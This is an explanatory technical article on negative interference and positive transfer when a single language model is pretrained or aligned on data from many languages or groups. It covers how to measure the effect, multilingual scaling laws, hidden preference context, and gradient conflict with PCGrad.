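# Negative interference when one model is aligned with data from many groups

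## One model, many groups: what interference means and how to tell it from other losses

In machine learning, negative interference occurs when adding one group's data to a model's training makes the model worse for another group. If the added data helps the other group instead, the effect is called positive transfer. A group can be any subpopulation that the model serves, such as the speakers of a language or dialect, the people of a country, or people who share a demographic trait or an outlook. The problem matters for language models because developers seldom build a separate model for each group. The same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, usually produce the answers for Swahili and English speakers, Indians and Americans, and religious and secular people.

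### From raw text to a weighted sum

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The pretrained model is good at continuing text but poor at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from a large pretrained Meta model. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about governors, gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

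Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model still predicts the next token, but it now trains on curated prompts paired with good answers, so it learns to answer them.

After that come preference data. Annotators, or a model standing in for them, look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to these choices. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and its training loss on a pair is

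−log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen answer's score pulls ahead. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It keeps the same loss but replaces r(x, y) with β·log( M(y|x) / M_ref(y|x) ). This term measures how much more probable an answer is under M, the model being trained, than under M_ref, a frozen earlier copy, and the constant β scales it.

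The examples and judgements that developers use after pretraining are the alignment data. A model built for many languages goes through the same stages: *Apertus* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning on prompts in various languages, followed by training on preference data. With k groups in the data, the developer minimises a weighted sum of the groups' losses:

L(θ) = w₁·L₁(θ) + w₂·L₂(θ) + … + wₖ·Lₖ(θ)

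Here θ is the model's parameters, L₁ is the average loss on the first group's data, and the w's are the mixture weights. *CONGRAD* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) trains with DPO on ten languages and gives each the same weight. The share of the training data that comes from each group is the allocation. A developer can accidentally set the weights equal to the allocation by pooling all the examples and averaging their losses.

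A group's share of the dataset can differ from its share of the population. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two and discusses a standard correction, which multiplies each example's loss by its group's population share divided by its dataset share. If a group makes up 20% of the users and 2% of the data, each of its examples counts ten times. On average this gives the right loss for the whole population, but it also makes the estimate noisy, because a few examples now represent many people.

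Every term in the sum depends on the same θ, whatever the weights, so an update made for one group can change the answers all the other groups get.

### A loss compared with what?

Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020), in *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*, pretrained small models on English plus one other language and compared each with a model pretrained on the other language alone. They scored the models out of 100 on finding names in text. Arabic fell from 89.2 in the separate model to 86.9 in the shared one, and Telugu fell from 82.1 to 76.2, but Swahili rose from 85.1 to 86.1. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, used a formula for the same kind of comparison. They subtracted the multilingual model's loss on a language pair from the loss of a model trained only on that pair, then divided the difference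 by the single-pair model's loss. A negative result means interference.

In both studies, the separate model is trained only on the group's own data. One could instead give it as much data as the joint model has in total, all from that group. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), a study of 774 training runs, uses both comparisons for different purposes. To measure the loss from adding languages, it compares the multilingual model with a single-language model of the same size trained on the same total number of tokens. To measure how one language affects performance in another, it trains a model on the two in equal parts and counts the tokens needed to match a single-language model that has seen 42 billion. A model that needs 84 billion tokens scores zero, because it has seen 42 billion tokens of the target language and the other language has neither helped nor hurt. A model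 that needs 63 billion scores +0.5, and one that needs 105 billion scores −0.5.

A developer who already runs a joint model can make a more practical comparison with the same model before the new data was added. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives a small example that uses kinds of text instead of groups of people. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human-written and AI-written news to otherwise identical fine-tuning data made models better at telling the two apart in newspaper and textbook passages, but reversed their judgements on chat messages.

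These baselines can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose groups A, B and C each supply 10,000 preference pairs, and B's users say what percentage of the answers they get are good. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | Pairs from A | Pairs from B | Pairs from C | Good answers, according to B | Verdict on the joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 70% | |
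| Separate model, same total data | 0 | 30,000 | 0 | 76% | loss of 6 points |
| Separate model, B's data only | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 66% | gain of 4 points |
| Joint model before A was added | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 72% | loss of 2 points |

B does better with a shared model than with one trained only on its own 10,000 pairs. The benefit comes from C's data, which raises B from 66% to 72%. Adding A's data then lowers B by two points. The six-point loss in the second row is how much B would gain if the other 20,000 pairs had also come from B, so it is not evidence that A or C did any harm. For a small language, those extra pairs may not exist, and then the model used for comparison could not be trained.

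The size of the separate models also matters. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) trained networks on several vision tasks at once, such as estimating depth and finding edges. Their four-task networks did 10.69% worse on average than four separate networks that were each the same size. They did 4.86% better than four networks each a quarter of that size, which together used the same amount of compute as one four-task network.

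The effect of having more training data can also be mistaken for transfer. In *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025), a study of tasks about word meaning, the model fine-tuned on many languages had roughly ten times as much training data as any single-language model. When the amounts were equal, the English-only model performed best on most datasets.

Chance can also produce a gap, since two runs on the same data never give quite the same model. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) first measure how much English-only models with different random seeds differ from each other, and count only differences larger than that. Without such a check, a gap of a point or two between a joint model and a single run of a separate model may be due to chance.

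Some losses have nothing to do with other groups. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026), on a model for European Portuguese, describes a round of DPO after which some Portuguese-specific abilities tended to decline. The developers responded by adding 180,000 Portuguese preference pairs. Mathematics and instruction following had also declined, and the developers suspected that this was because the reward model favoured answers that ignored the task's constraints. Comparing the model before and after DPO shows that some Portuguese abilities declined, but attributing that decline to data in other languages would also require a run on the Portuguese pairs alone.

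An average across groups can hide losses for some of them. *Massively Multilingual Joint Segmentation and Glossing* (2026) compares one multilingual model with separate models for nine languages on splitting words into parts and labelling what each part means. The shared model is better on average. On labelling, it is far better for six languages but slightly worse for the three with the most data. Moving from separate models to the shared one is therefore not a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one group better off and none worse off.

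A situation is Pareto optimal when no further Pareto improvement is possible. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) proves that, with noiseless preferences, any policy that is optimal for a single group is Pareto optimal for all of them together. Pareto optimality is therefore a weak recommendation, since a model can be Pareto optimal while serving one group perfectly and ignoring everyone else.

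### Four ways to lose

Even when a loss is real and other groups' data is behind it, the reason can differ, and so can the cure.

The most mundane reason for a loss is a fixed budget of examples or training steps, where more for A means less for B. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, isolated this effect with models of 1.1 billion parameters and 30 languages. When they held the total at 100 billion tokens and raised the share of English, the loss on the other languages began to climb once English passed about 40%. When they instead held the non-English text at 90 billion tokens and added English on top, English could reach 60% of the mixture with hardly any effect on the rest. The other languages had done worse in the first setup because they had less text of their own. Some of the Arabic and Telugu losses in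 Wang and colleagues' experiment may be of this kind, since the bilingual models seem to have had the same number of training steps as the separate ones and had to divide them between two languages.

Limited capacity is a separate problem. A model of a given size can store only so much, so B may do worse even with all its data in place. In multilingual pretraining this is called the "curse of multilinguality". The obvious test is to train a larger model. In one of Shaham and colleagues' set-ups, interference was severe at 11 million and 44 million parameters but gone at 176 million.

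The gradient of A's loss is the direction in which changing the parameters raises that loss fastest, and training steps the opposite way. The gradients of A and B conflict when their dot product is negative, which means that a small step based on A's gradient alone lowers A's loss but raises B's. Joint training combines both gradients, each with its own weight, so B's loss rises only if A's share of the step raises it more than B's share lowers it. Conflict therefore suggests that a group may end up worse off but doesn't prove it. It is also hard to separate cleanly from limited capacity. Wang and colleagues take the conflicts they find as a hint that languages are competing for the same limited parameters.

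The last cause is disagreement about what a good answer is. If A's members prefer one of two replies to a prompt and B's members prefer the other, a pooled reward, meaning a single reward function fitted to everybody's judgements, still has to rank one reply higher for everyone. A bigger model will not help, and more data will only give a more exact measure of the disagreement.

Not every split among annotators is a disagreement in this sense. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that the usual method assumes that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators differ. But only some responses express stable preferences. Others express weak preferences that depend on how the question was asked, or no preference at all. Averaging is a sensible way to treat noise, but when two groups really want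 different things, it can give an answer that suits neither.

### Groups that show in the prompt and groups that do not

Disagreement between groups must make the model worse for some of them only when the input doesn't show which group is asking. If Swahili and English speakers want different answers to the same question, the model can give both groups what they want, because the input shows which language the question is in. But a question in English about abortion or household budgets usually doesn't reveal the asker's religion, income or politics, so the model can't adapt its answer to them.

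*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a minimal example of the value lost when a model cannot tell groups apart. There are two equally common types of user and two possible answers. Each type prefers a different answer, and gets a value of 1 from that answer and 0 from the other. If the model cannot tell the types apart, it must give everyone the first answer with the same probability p, so the average value is ½·p + ½·(1 − p) = ½ for any p. If the input reveals the type, the model can give each user their preferred answer, and the average is 1.

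Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's judgements but is not available to the reward model. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose developer asks users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, US federal aid for low-income students. Most users come from well-off families and prefer other content. Training on this feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money. The reward model has no input that distinguishes the two groups of students.

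Groups can fall between visible and hidden. Brodkey and colleagues note that chatbots with user accounts have custom instructions, settings and a memory of past conversations, which can reveal a group that the prompt does not. The wording of a prompt can also reveal some attributes. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) reports a human audit of posts without demographic labels, in which some attributes related to gender and marriage could still be inferred from context, but political ones hardly at all. Language is only a rough guide to what people want, since the speakers of any large language disagree among themselves.

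Visibility also doesn't remove the other three causes. Even when the language of every prompt is clear, the budget is just as limited and the parameters are still shared. Mukherjee and colleagues trained 40 small models, some on English alone and some on English plus one of eight other languages, and measured where English concepts fell along contrasts such as red versus white. Adding a second language shifted those positions more than changing the random seed did, even when both models were trained on the same amount of English. Such a shift doesn't necessarily make any answer worse, but it shows that a second language can change how a model represents text in the first.

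## Competition for capacity when languages are added

Most of what researchers know about limited capacity comes from pretraining experiments that add languages to a model of fixed size. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) called the resulting drop in performance the curse of multilinguality. They pretrained models on Wikipedia text in up to 100 languages and tested them on XNLI, a benchmark in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Going from 7 languages to 15 raised scores, especially for languages with little text, such as Swahili and Urdu. Adding more languages after that lowered scores in every language, and average accuracy was 67.7% with 100 languages, compared with 71.8% with 7.

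Conneau and colleagues then widened the network as they added languages. The wider model with 30 languages matched the one with 7, but a still wider model with 100 languages did not. They attributed this to the vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens into which a model cuts its text, which had stayed at 150,000 entries as the number of languages grew. In a separate test, they enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and narrowed the rest of the network to keep the parameter count constant, and accuracy still rose by 2.8%. "Capacity" can therefore refer to the size of the vocabulary as well as the size of the network.

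Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, trained more than 10,000 models, each with at most about 45 million parameters, for 252 languages. Each target language kept its own vocabulary and all its own text when the researchers added text from ten other languages, so neither a crowded vocabulary nor less text in the target language could cause a loss. They expressed the results as the amount of text a single-language model of the same size would need to do as well.

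For a language with only a million tokens of text, adding ten similar languages helped as much as adding up to 33% more text in that language, and adding ten dissimilar ones helped as much as adding up to 22% more. For a language with a billion tokens, adding a billion tokens from other languages hurt as much as deleting 63% of its own text in the largest models tested, and 88% in the smallest. Similar languages did slightly more harm than dissimilar ones in this case. The harm shrank as the models grew, as one would expect if limited capacity was the cause. But the largest models had only 45 million parameters, which is very small for a language model, so the experiments could not show how much harm remains at the sizes people use.

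### A law for the cost of more languages

Longpre and colleagues extended the measurements to models with 8 billion parameters. For this part of their study they trained models from 10 million parameters upwards on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, and every language in a mixture supplied the same number of tokens. They then fitted a formula for the loss on a target language:

L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

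K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens in the target language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is never perfectly predictable. The next term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the last is the loss from limited data. A and B set how large these two terms are, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as the model or the data grows. With K = 1, the formula reduces to a standard scaling law for a single language. The exponents φ and ψ describe how each term changes as languages are added.

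The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. The positive φ means that added languages take up model capacity. The negative ψ reflects positive transfer, in which text in other languages partly makes up for missing text in the target language. Quadrupling the number of languages multiplies the size term by 4^0.11, or about 1.16, and the data term by 4^−0.04, or about 0.95.

If the model's size and each language's data stay the same, differentiating the formula with respect to K shows that adding languages raises the loss only when the size term is more than about 36% (0.04/0.11) of the data term. The formula therefore predicts that adding languages will hurt small models with plenty of text and help large models with little text. This matches Chang and colleagues' results, in which performance improved for languages with a million tokens and worsened for languages with a billion.

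To serve r times as many languages without worsening performance in any of them, a developer uses the least compute by restoring each term to its old value separately. This means increasing N by a factor of r^(φ/α) for the size term and changing D by a factor of r^(ψ/β) for the data term. For r = 4, Longpre and colleagues calculate that this requires 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total data. That total is split among four times as many languages, so each has 2.74/4 = 0.685 of its former amount, about 32% less.

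A hypothetical model has 2 billion parameters and is trained on 10 languages with 20 billion tokens each, or 200 billion in total. To serve 40 languages equally well, it would need 2.8 billion parameters and 548 billion tokens, or 13.7 billion per language. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it rises by a factor of 1.4 × 2.74, or about 3.8. The number of languages rises by a factor of four, so training compute per language hardly changes. If the languages shared nothing, the model would need four times the parameters instead of 1.4 times. However, the larger model costs more to run for all users, including those of the original ten languages.

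The calculation also assumes that enough text exists. The corpus in this study has about 770 million tokens of Swahili, so training on 13.7 billion would take about 18 passes through it, and the formula counts a repeated token as if it were new. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, fitted a related law and tried to predict the losses of a larger model trained on 200 languages. The largest errors were for languages whose text was repeated many times in training. Discounting repeated text reduced the overall prediction error by 45%.

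### Which languages help which

The formula is the same whichever languages are added, but Longpre and colleagues also scored individual pairs by how many tokens a bilingual model needs to match a single-language one. Positive scores mean help and negative scores mean interference. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest of the table, which covers 38 languages in both directions. For the estimates, they took a model already trained on hundreds of languages, trained it further on one language at a time, and recorded how the loss in the other languages changed. A statistical model then predicted the transfer scores from these changes, explaining 85% of the variation in cross-validation.

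On average, two languages trained together interfere with each other, with a mean score of −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. By the definition of the score, a model trained on both languages needs about 47 billion tokens of the target language in the first case and 50 billion in the second to reach the loss that the single-language model reaches with 42 billion. Sharing a language family also raises the score, though by less. Spanish and Portuguese help each other, as do Swedish and Norwegian, and Indonesian and Malay. English is among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main table. Urdu and Pashto have clearly negative scores with every other language.

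Chang and colleagues had found that shared vocabulary mattered little. In their experiments, grammatical similarity explained 24.2% of the variation in results, and adding geography and vocabulary raised this only to 26.4%. The two teams' findings may differ because they split text into tokens differently. Chang and colleagues gave each target language its own vocabulary, whereas Longpre and colleagues used a single vocabulary of 64,000 tokens, many of which can be shared by languages with the same alphabet.

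Relatedness also matters less when a language has enough text of its own. Foroutan and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on Slavic languages, with English, Russian or both making up the largest share of the data. When that share was at most half, the other languages did about as well with English as with Russian. When it was 60% or more, leaving little text in the smaller languages, Russian was slightly better. Combining English and Russian gave the lowest loss.

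When one language helps another, the help is often not mutual. Across all pairs in Longpre and colleagues' table, the correlation between A's effect on B and B's effect on A is −0.11, so knowing one effect is almost no use in predicting the other. French and Spanish have similar effects on each other, as do Russian and Ukrainian, but the effects are very unequal between Chinese and Farsi and between Russian and Vietnamese. A developer who adds Chinese text because it helps Farsi therefore has to check separately how the Farsi text affects Chinese.

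Most of the scores are estimates, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single number in the table. Scores for pairs of languages are also not enough to determine what one language contributes to a mixture of thirty. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) instead uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that credits each member of a group with its average contribution across possible subgroups.

Model size changed these scores more than training time did. The gap between a helpful pair, such as Spanish text for Portuguese, and an interfering pair, such as English text for Chinese, appeared early in training and stayed about the same. In larger models, interfering pairs scored closer to zero.

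### Four hundred languages and a steady loss

Foroutan and colleagues found little sign of the curse of multilinguality. When they varied the share of English in a fixed amount of training data, the loss in other languages rose only when that share was too large. The pattern was the same in models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Benchmark scores in the other languages held up even at shares of English where the loss rose.

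They then varied the number of languages. Each of these models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 40 billion were English and the other 60 billion came from 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 languages. The researchers divided the 60 billion in two ways. Natural sampling gives each language a share proportional to the amount of text available in it. Temperature sampling flattens the shares, so languages with little text get more than their proportional share and languages with a lot of text get less.

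FineWeb2, the web corpus that Foroutan and colleagues used for this experiment, has 1.7 terabytes of German and 310 megabytes of Yoruba, according to *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (Paudel, Ginn and colleagues, 2026). Natural sampling would give German about 5,500 times as much of the training data as Yoruba. Temperature sampling at the setting used in the experiment would reduce this to about 14 times.

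| Languages besides English | English loss, natural sampling | English loss, temperature sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 |

Going from 25 languages to 400 made no difference to English loss under natural sampling, but under temperature sampling the loss rose slightly with each increase in the number of languages. English had 40 billion tokens in every run, so having fewer English tokens cannot explain the rise.

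Foroutan and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to data quality, because text in very small languages is often noisy and temperature sampling uses more of it. They also argue that English benefits from text in large related languages such as German and French, which lose tokens when the shares become flatter. Part of the rise may therefore come from English getting less of this benefit rather than from harm caused by the small languages, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

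The benchmark results are harder to explain. With 25 languages, the English scores averaged 50.1% under natural sampling and 43.2% under temperature sampling, although the losses under the two methods were almost the same. Loss on held-out text evidently does not fully predict how well a model performs tasks. Adding languages changed the benchmark averages by less than their margins of error.

The results for the other languages were similar to those for English. Under natural sampling, their loss stayed about the same as the researchers added more languages. Under temperature sampling, it rose by up to about 0.1, partly because each expansion left fewer tokens for the languages already in the mixture. When the researchers kept the number of tokens for those languages constant, the loss still rose, but by less. Only this remaining rise can be interference from the added text, and noise in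 that text may account for some of it.

Introducing languages in stages is one possible way to avoid competition between them, and Foroutan and colleagues compared four schedules. The first model saw all the languages from the start. The second saw only English for the first quarter of training, then all the languages. The third also started with only English, but added Arabic, Chinese and Russian in the second quarter and the rest after that. The fourth started with those four languages together and added the rest later. Languages outside these four ended with nearly the same loss under every schedule. English did better when it came early because those runs contained more English text. Each time new languages were added, the loss on the earlier ones jumped and then recovered.

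### What each study held fixed

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, and much of the difference comes from how they add languages. Longpre and colleagues give each language in a mixture the same number of tokens. Under natural sampling, most of the 60 billion non-English tokens go to a few large languages, and the four-hundredth language gets almost none. A model trained on 400 languages in those proportions therefore has little more to learn than one trained on 25. Foroutan and colleagues did find that loss rose under temperature sampling, which lies between equal and natural allocation.

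The baselines also differ. Longpre and colleagues compare the multilingual model with a single-language model trained on the same total number of tokens, so the penalty they plot includes the effect of having less text in the target language. Their formula excludes this effect because D counts only tokens in the target language. The remaining penalty is mild (φ = 0.11), and transfer partly offsets it.

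The formula gives a reason to expect Foroutan and colleagues' result. Their models had 3 billion parameters, which is fairly large for a training set of 100 billion tokens divided among many languages. For most of those languages, the data term should be much larger than the size term, so adding languages should do little harm or help slightly. This is an extrapolation, because Longpre and colleagues fitted the formula to equal shares and at most 50 languages, but the predicted direction matches the result.

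Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, tested how much such choices matter. They trained small four-layer models on up to 100 languages, varying whether total training grew with the number of languages, whether the languages had equal or realistic shares, and whether the final score averaged all the languages or only a fixed set of ten. In four of the eight combinations, all their measures got worse as languages were added. In the other four, at least one measure stayed stable or improved, and in these the tested languages generally kept a large number of tokens. For example, the scores barely changed with growing compute, realistic shares and a fixed set of ten large languages.

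For models with billions of parameters, then, adding a language seems to take a small but real amount of capacity from the others, and how a developer divides the tokens can easily matter more. This evidence does not support, as a general rule, Foroutan and colleagues' advice to put effort into cleaning data rather than balancing it. Natural sampling protects the languages already in the model largely by giving the new ones very little data, and speakers of a small language may reasonably object to that.

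### How much room does a language need?

An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a word or a sentence, and its dimension is the length of the list. The main result in Bafna and colleagues is a theorem about how many dimensions a space needs to hold L languages perfectly, which requires three conditions. First, the concepts in every language must have the same order of similarity as in a good reference space, so if "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark" in the reference, the same must hold for the German words. Second, a word must be closer to its translations than to any word for a different concept. Third, any two points must be at least a fixed distance apart. Without this third condition, one could put all the translations of a word in the same place.

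The proof builds such a space by attaching a short tag that identifies the language to the reference vector for each concept. In the simplest version, where tags and concept vectors both have length 1, two concepts with similarity s in the reference space have similarity (s + 1)/2 within every language, so the order of similarities stays the same. Two translations of one concept have similarity (1 + t)/2, where t is the similarity between their languages' tags. If no two concepts in the reference space have similarity greater than γ, the similarity between words for different concepts never exceeds (γ + 1)/2, and translations are always closer as long as t is greater than γ.

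The tags must therefore be close together but still distinguishable. The number of distinguishable points that fit into such a region of a sphere grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. No other construction can achieve slower growth, because any single word's versions in the L languages must also be distinguishable from one another. Bafna and colleagues show that 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages, roughly the number that exist. The smaller of Conneau and colleagues' two main models already had 768 dimensions.

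This proves that a good arrangement exists, but not that training will find it. Training starts from random numbers and learns from text that is noisy and very unequal between languages. The theorem also counts only the length of the vectors. A model needs further parameters to turn German or Yoruba text into the right vector, and these have to store the words and grammar of each language. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) names two other places where capacity may run short: the vocabulary, and the attention heads, the parts of the network that relate words to their context. Bafna and colleagues also assume that all languages have the same concepts with the same relations between them, and they acknowledge that concepts specific to one language would require extra dimensions. In their own small models, representations do get worse under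 some conditions.

In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026) trained models that read text as images cut into small patches, so the languages had no token vocabulary to share. They began with English, Hindi, Chinese and Ukrainian and went up to 16 languages. Each language had about 7.5 billion patches in every model, and larger training batches kept the number of passes over each language the same. Even so, at 86 million parameters, the 16-language model scored lower than the 4-language model on the original four languages on all five benchmarks. A 16-language model with 307 million parameters scored higher than the smaller 4-language model on all five.

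Since each language kept its data and its compute, and no vocabulary could fill up, limited network capacity is the most natural explanation. But Kesen and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance may account for small differences. They also didn't train a 307-million-parameter model on only four languages. Such a model might have done better still, which would mean the larger network offset the curse without removing it.

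In their models, adding four languages written in the Latin alphabet hurt the original four about as much as adding four in new scripts. This is only weak evidence against Longpre and colleagues' finding that a shared script helps, because English was the only one of the original four written in the Latin alphabet.

Dag and colleagues changed capacity in another way, using mixture-of-experts models. In these models, parts of the network exist in several versions, called experts, and each token passes through only some of them (one, in this study). Adding experts increases the number of stored parameters while computation per token stays about the same. The researchers measured loss on the same 12 languages as the total went from 12 to 200, with the same number of tokens for each. The extra parameters were enough to remove most of the rise in loss, which was 83% smaller with 32 experts than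 in an ordinary model with equal computation per token. Repeat runs with different random seeds also showed a smaller rise.

In a representative setting, extra capacity brought the average loss back to its level before the expansion, but many of the original languages were still worse off. The average hid this because other languages had improved. An expansion that keeps the average steady is therefore not necessarily a Pareto improvement, and a developer who has promised not to harm existing users needs to check each language separately.

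The evidence for models in current use is less direct. Paudel and colleagues compared a small and a large model from each of two families, Qwen 3.5 (0.8 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion). They measured how far the small model's next-token predictions diverged from the large model's in 13 languages. The divergence tended to be greater in languages with less text, as one would expect if small models run out of capacity for those languages first. But the correlation was only moderate, and differences in grammar or in relatedness to larger languages could also produce it. The study also had no single-language model for comparison, so it shows where small models are weak but not that other languages caused the weakness.

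### From pretraining to alignment data

All these results concern pretraining, and Foroutan and colleagues list post-training among the questions they could not study. The values of φ and ψ describe how well a model predicts text after billions of tokens, so a developer can't use them to predict how 10,000 Hindi preference pairs will change the answers that Tamil speakers get. Alignment datasets are also tiny by comparison, so they are less likely to exhaust a large model's capacity.

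Some of the findings probably carry over to alignment. Alignment trains the same parameters, so a small model that had too little capacity for its languages in pretraining still has too little when alignment begins. Starting from a shared multilingual model also helps. Longpre and colleagues compared single-language models trained from scratch with models that began from a multilingual checkpoint and continued in one language. The models with the multilingual start performed better until they had trained on 144 to 283 billion further tokens, depending on the language. Alignment datasets are far smaller than that, so for most groups a separately pretrained model would be a poor alternative, even if interference has made the shared one worse for them.

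Loss jumped when Foroutan and colleagues introduced new languages, which is a reason for caution in alignment. The loss recovered, but the model was still training on the earlier languages. Because alignment comes at the end of training, a model that serves fifty languages but is aligned on data in only ten may have no later stage in which to recover its performance in the other forty.

Some evidence also comes from labelled examples, which are closer to alignment data than raw text is. Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, trained a very small model, with 1.49 million parameters, to correct informal spellings such as "tmrw". A score of 0 means the model did no better than leaving the text alone, and 1 means perfect correction. Across ten of the twelve datasets, the average score peaked at 0.316 with two languages and fell to 0.191 with all twelve. English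 fell from 0.384 on its own to 0.088. The decline was steeper when Rahbar held the total number of examples fixed. The other two datasets, Spanish and Italian, had the fewest words to correct. The model made the text in both worse, but less so when it also trained on other languages.

Rahbar attributes the problem to capacity, but uses the word broadly to include the smaller amount of training each language gets. Every run had at most 8,000 steps, however many languages it covered, so a model with twelve languages had less training time for each. The languages may also conflict, because the model reads one word at a time with no label for the language. For example, the English "u" should become "you", but "u" is already a correct word in Dutch. A larger model still couldn't get both right, because the same input needs a different output in each language.

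## Conflicting updates to shared parameters

Rahbar's spelling corrector had to treat the word "u" in opposite ways for English and Dutch. Most conflicts between groups are only partial, with the two sets of data pushing some parameters in similar directions and others in opposite directions. Whether a group ends up worse off then depends on how training combines the updates.

### How the larger gradient wins

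For example, a model with two parameters might have the gradient g₁ = (3, 0) for group 1's loss and g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) for group 2's loss. The gradients conflict because their dot product, 3 × (−0.6) + 0 × 0.8 = −1.8, is negative. Ordinary training adds the gradients to get (2.4, 0.8) and moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction.

The learning rate η is a small number that scales each step. A step against a direction d changes a loss with gradient g by about −η(g·d). Group 1's loss therefore changes by about −7.2η, a large improvement. Group 2's loss changes by about −η(−0.6 × 2.4 + 0.8 × 0.8) = +0.8η, so it rises even though group 2's own gradient was part of the sum.

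Group 2's loss rises only when the part of g₁ that opposes g₂ is longer than g₂ itself. At this angle (the cosine is −0.6), g₁ has to be more than 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as long as g₂. If g₁ kept its direction but had the same length as g₂, it would be (1, 0). The gradients would still conflict, but their sum would be (0.4, 0.8) and both losses would fall by 0.4η.

Having more data affects the pooled update in the same way as having a longer gradient. Suppose both groups have gradients of length 1, but group 1 supplies 75% of the examples. The average gradient is 0.75 × (1, 0) + 0.25 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.2), which has the same direction as the harmful sum above. Several groups that agree can also outweigh one that doesn't. If two groups have gradient (1, 0) and a third has (−0.6, 0.8), the sum is (1.4, 0.8), and the third group's loss rises by 0.2η.

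These figures hold only for very small steps. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) argue that conflicting gradients do the most damage when one is much longer than the other and the curvature is high, meaning that the gradients change quickly as the parameters move. A training step of ordinary size then helps the group with the longer gradient less than that gradient predicts, and hurts the other group more. They call the combination of conflict, unequal gradient lengths and high curvature the "tragic triad".

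### Projecting the conflict away

Yu and colleagues' remedy is PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". It leaves gradients alone if they agree. If g₁·g₂ is negative, it replaces g₁ with

g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

where |g₂| is the length of g₂, and it treats g₂ in the same way with the roles swapped. In the example, g₁ becomes (3, 0) + 1.8 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1.92, 1.44), which is at right angles to g₂ and so no longer opposes it. Likewise g₂ becomes (−0.6, 0.8) + 0.2 × (3, 0) = (0, 0.8). The new sum is (1.92, 2.24).

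| Direction | Change in group 1's loss | Change in group 2's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum (2.4, 0.8) | −7.2η | +0.8η |
| PCGrad (1.92, 2.24) | −5.76η | −0.64η |

Both losses now fall, but group 1 improves by 1.44η less than before. Whenever plain summing would have hurt one group, PCGrad protects that group by slowing the other down. (Group 2 gains exactly what group 1 gives up only because of the numbers chosen here.)

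Yu and colleagues prove that with two convex losses and small enough steps, PCGrad either reaches the minimum of the summed loss or stops at a point where the gradients are exactly opposite. With gradients (3, 0) and (−1, 0), for instance, projection reduces both to zero and training halts, whereas the plain sum would keep moving the parameters in group 1's favour. At such a point, any small step that helps one group hurts the other. PCGrad can therefore avoid unnecessary harm, but it cannot resolve a real conflict between groups, and where it stops depends partly on where training began. In practice it rarely stalls, because gradients estimated from small batches of examples are noisy and almost never exactly opposite.

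With three or more groups, PCGrad compares each gradient with the others one at a time, in random order, and projects out any conflicting part. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a rival method, points out that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and that its convergence guarantee covers only two tasks. The paper also suggests that, because the random order matters, removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right.

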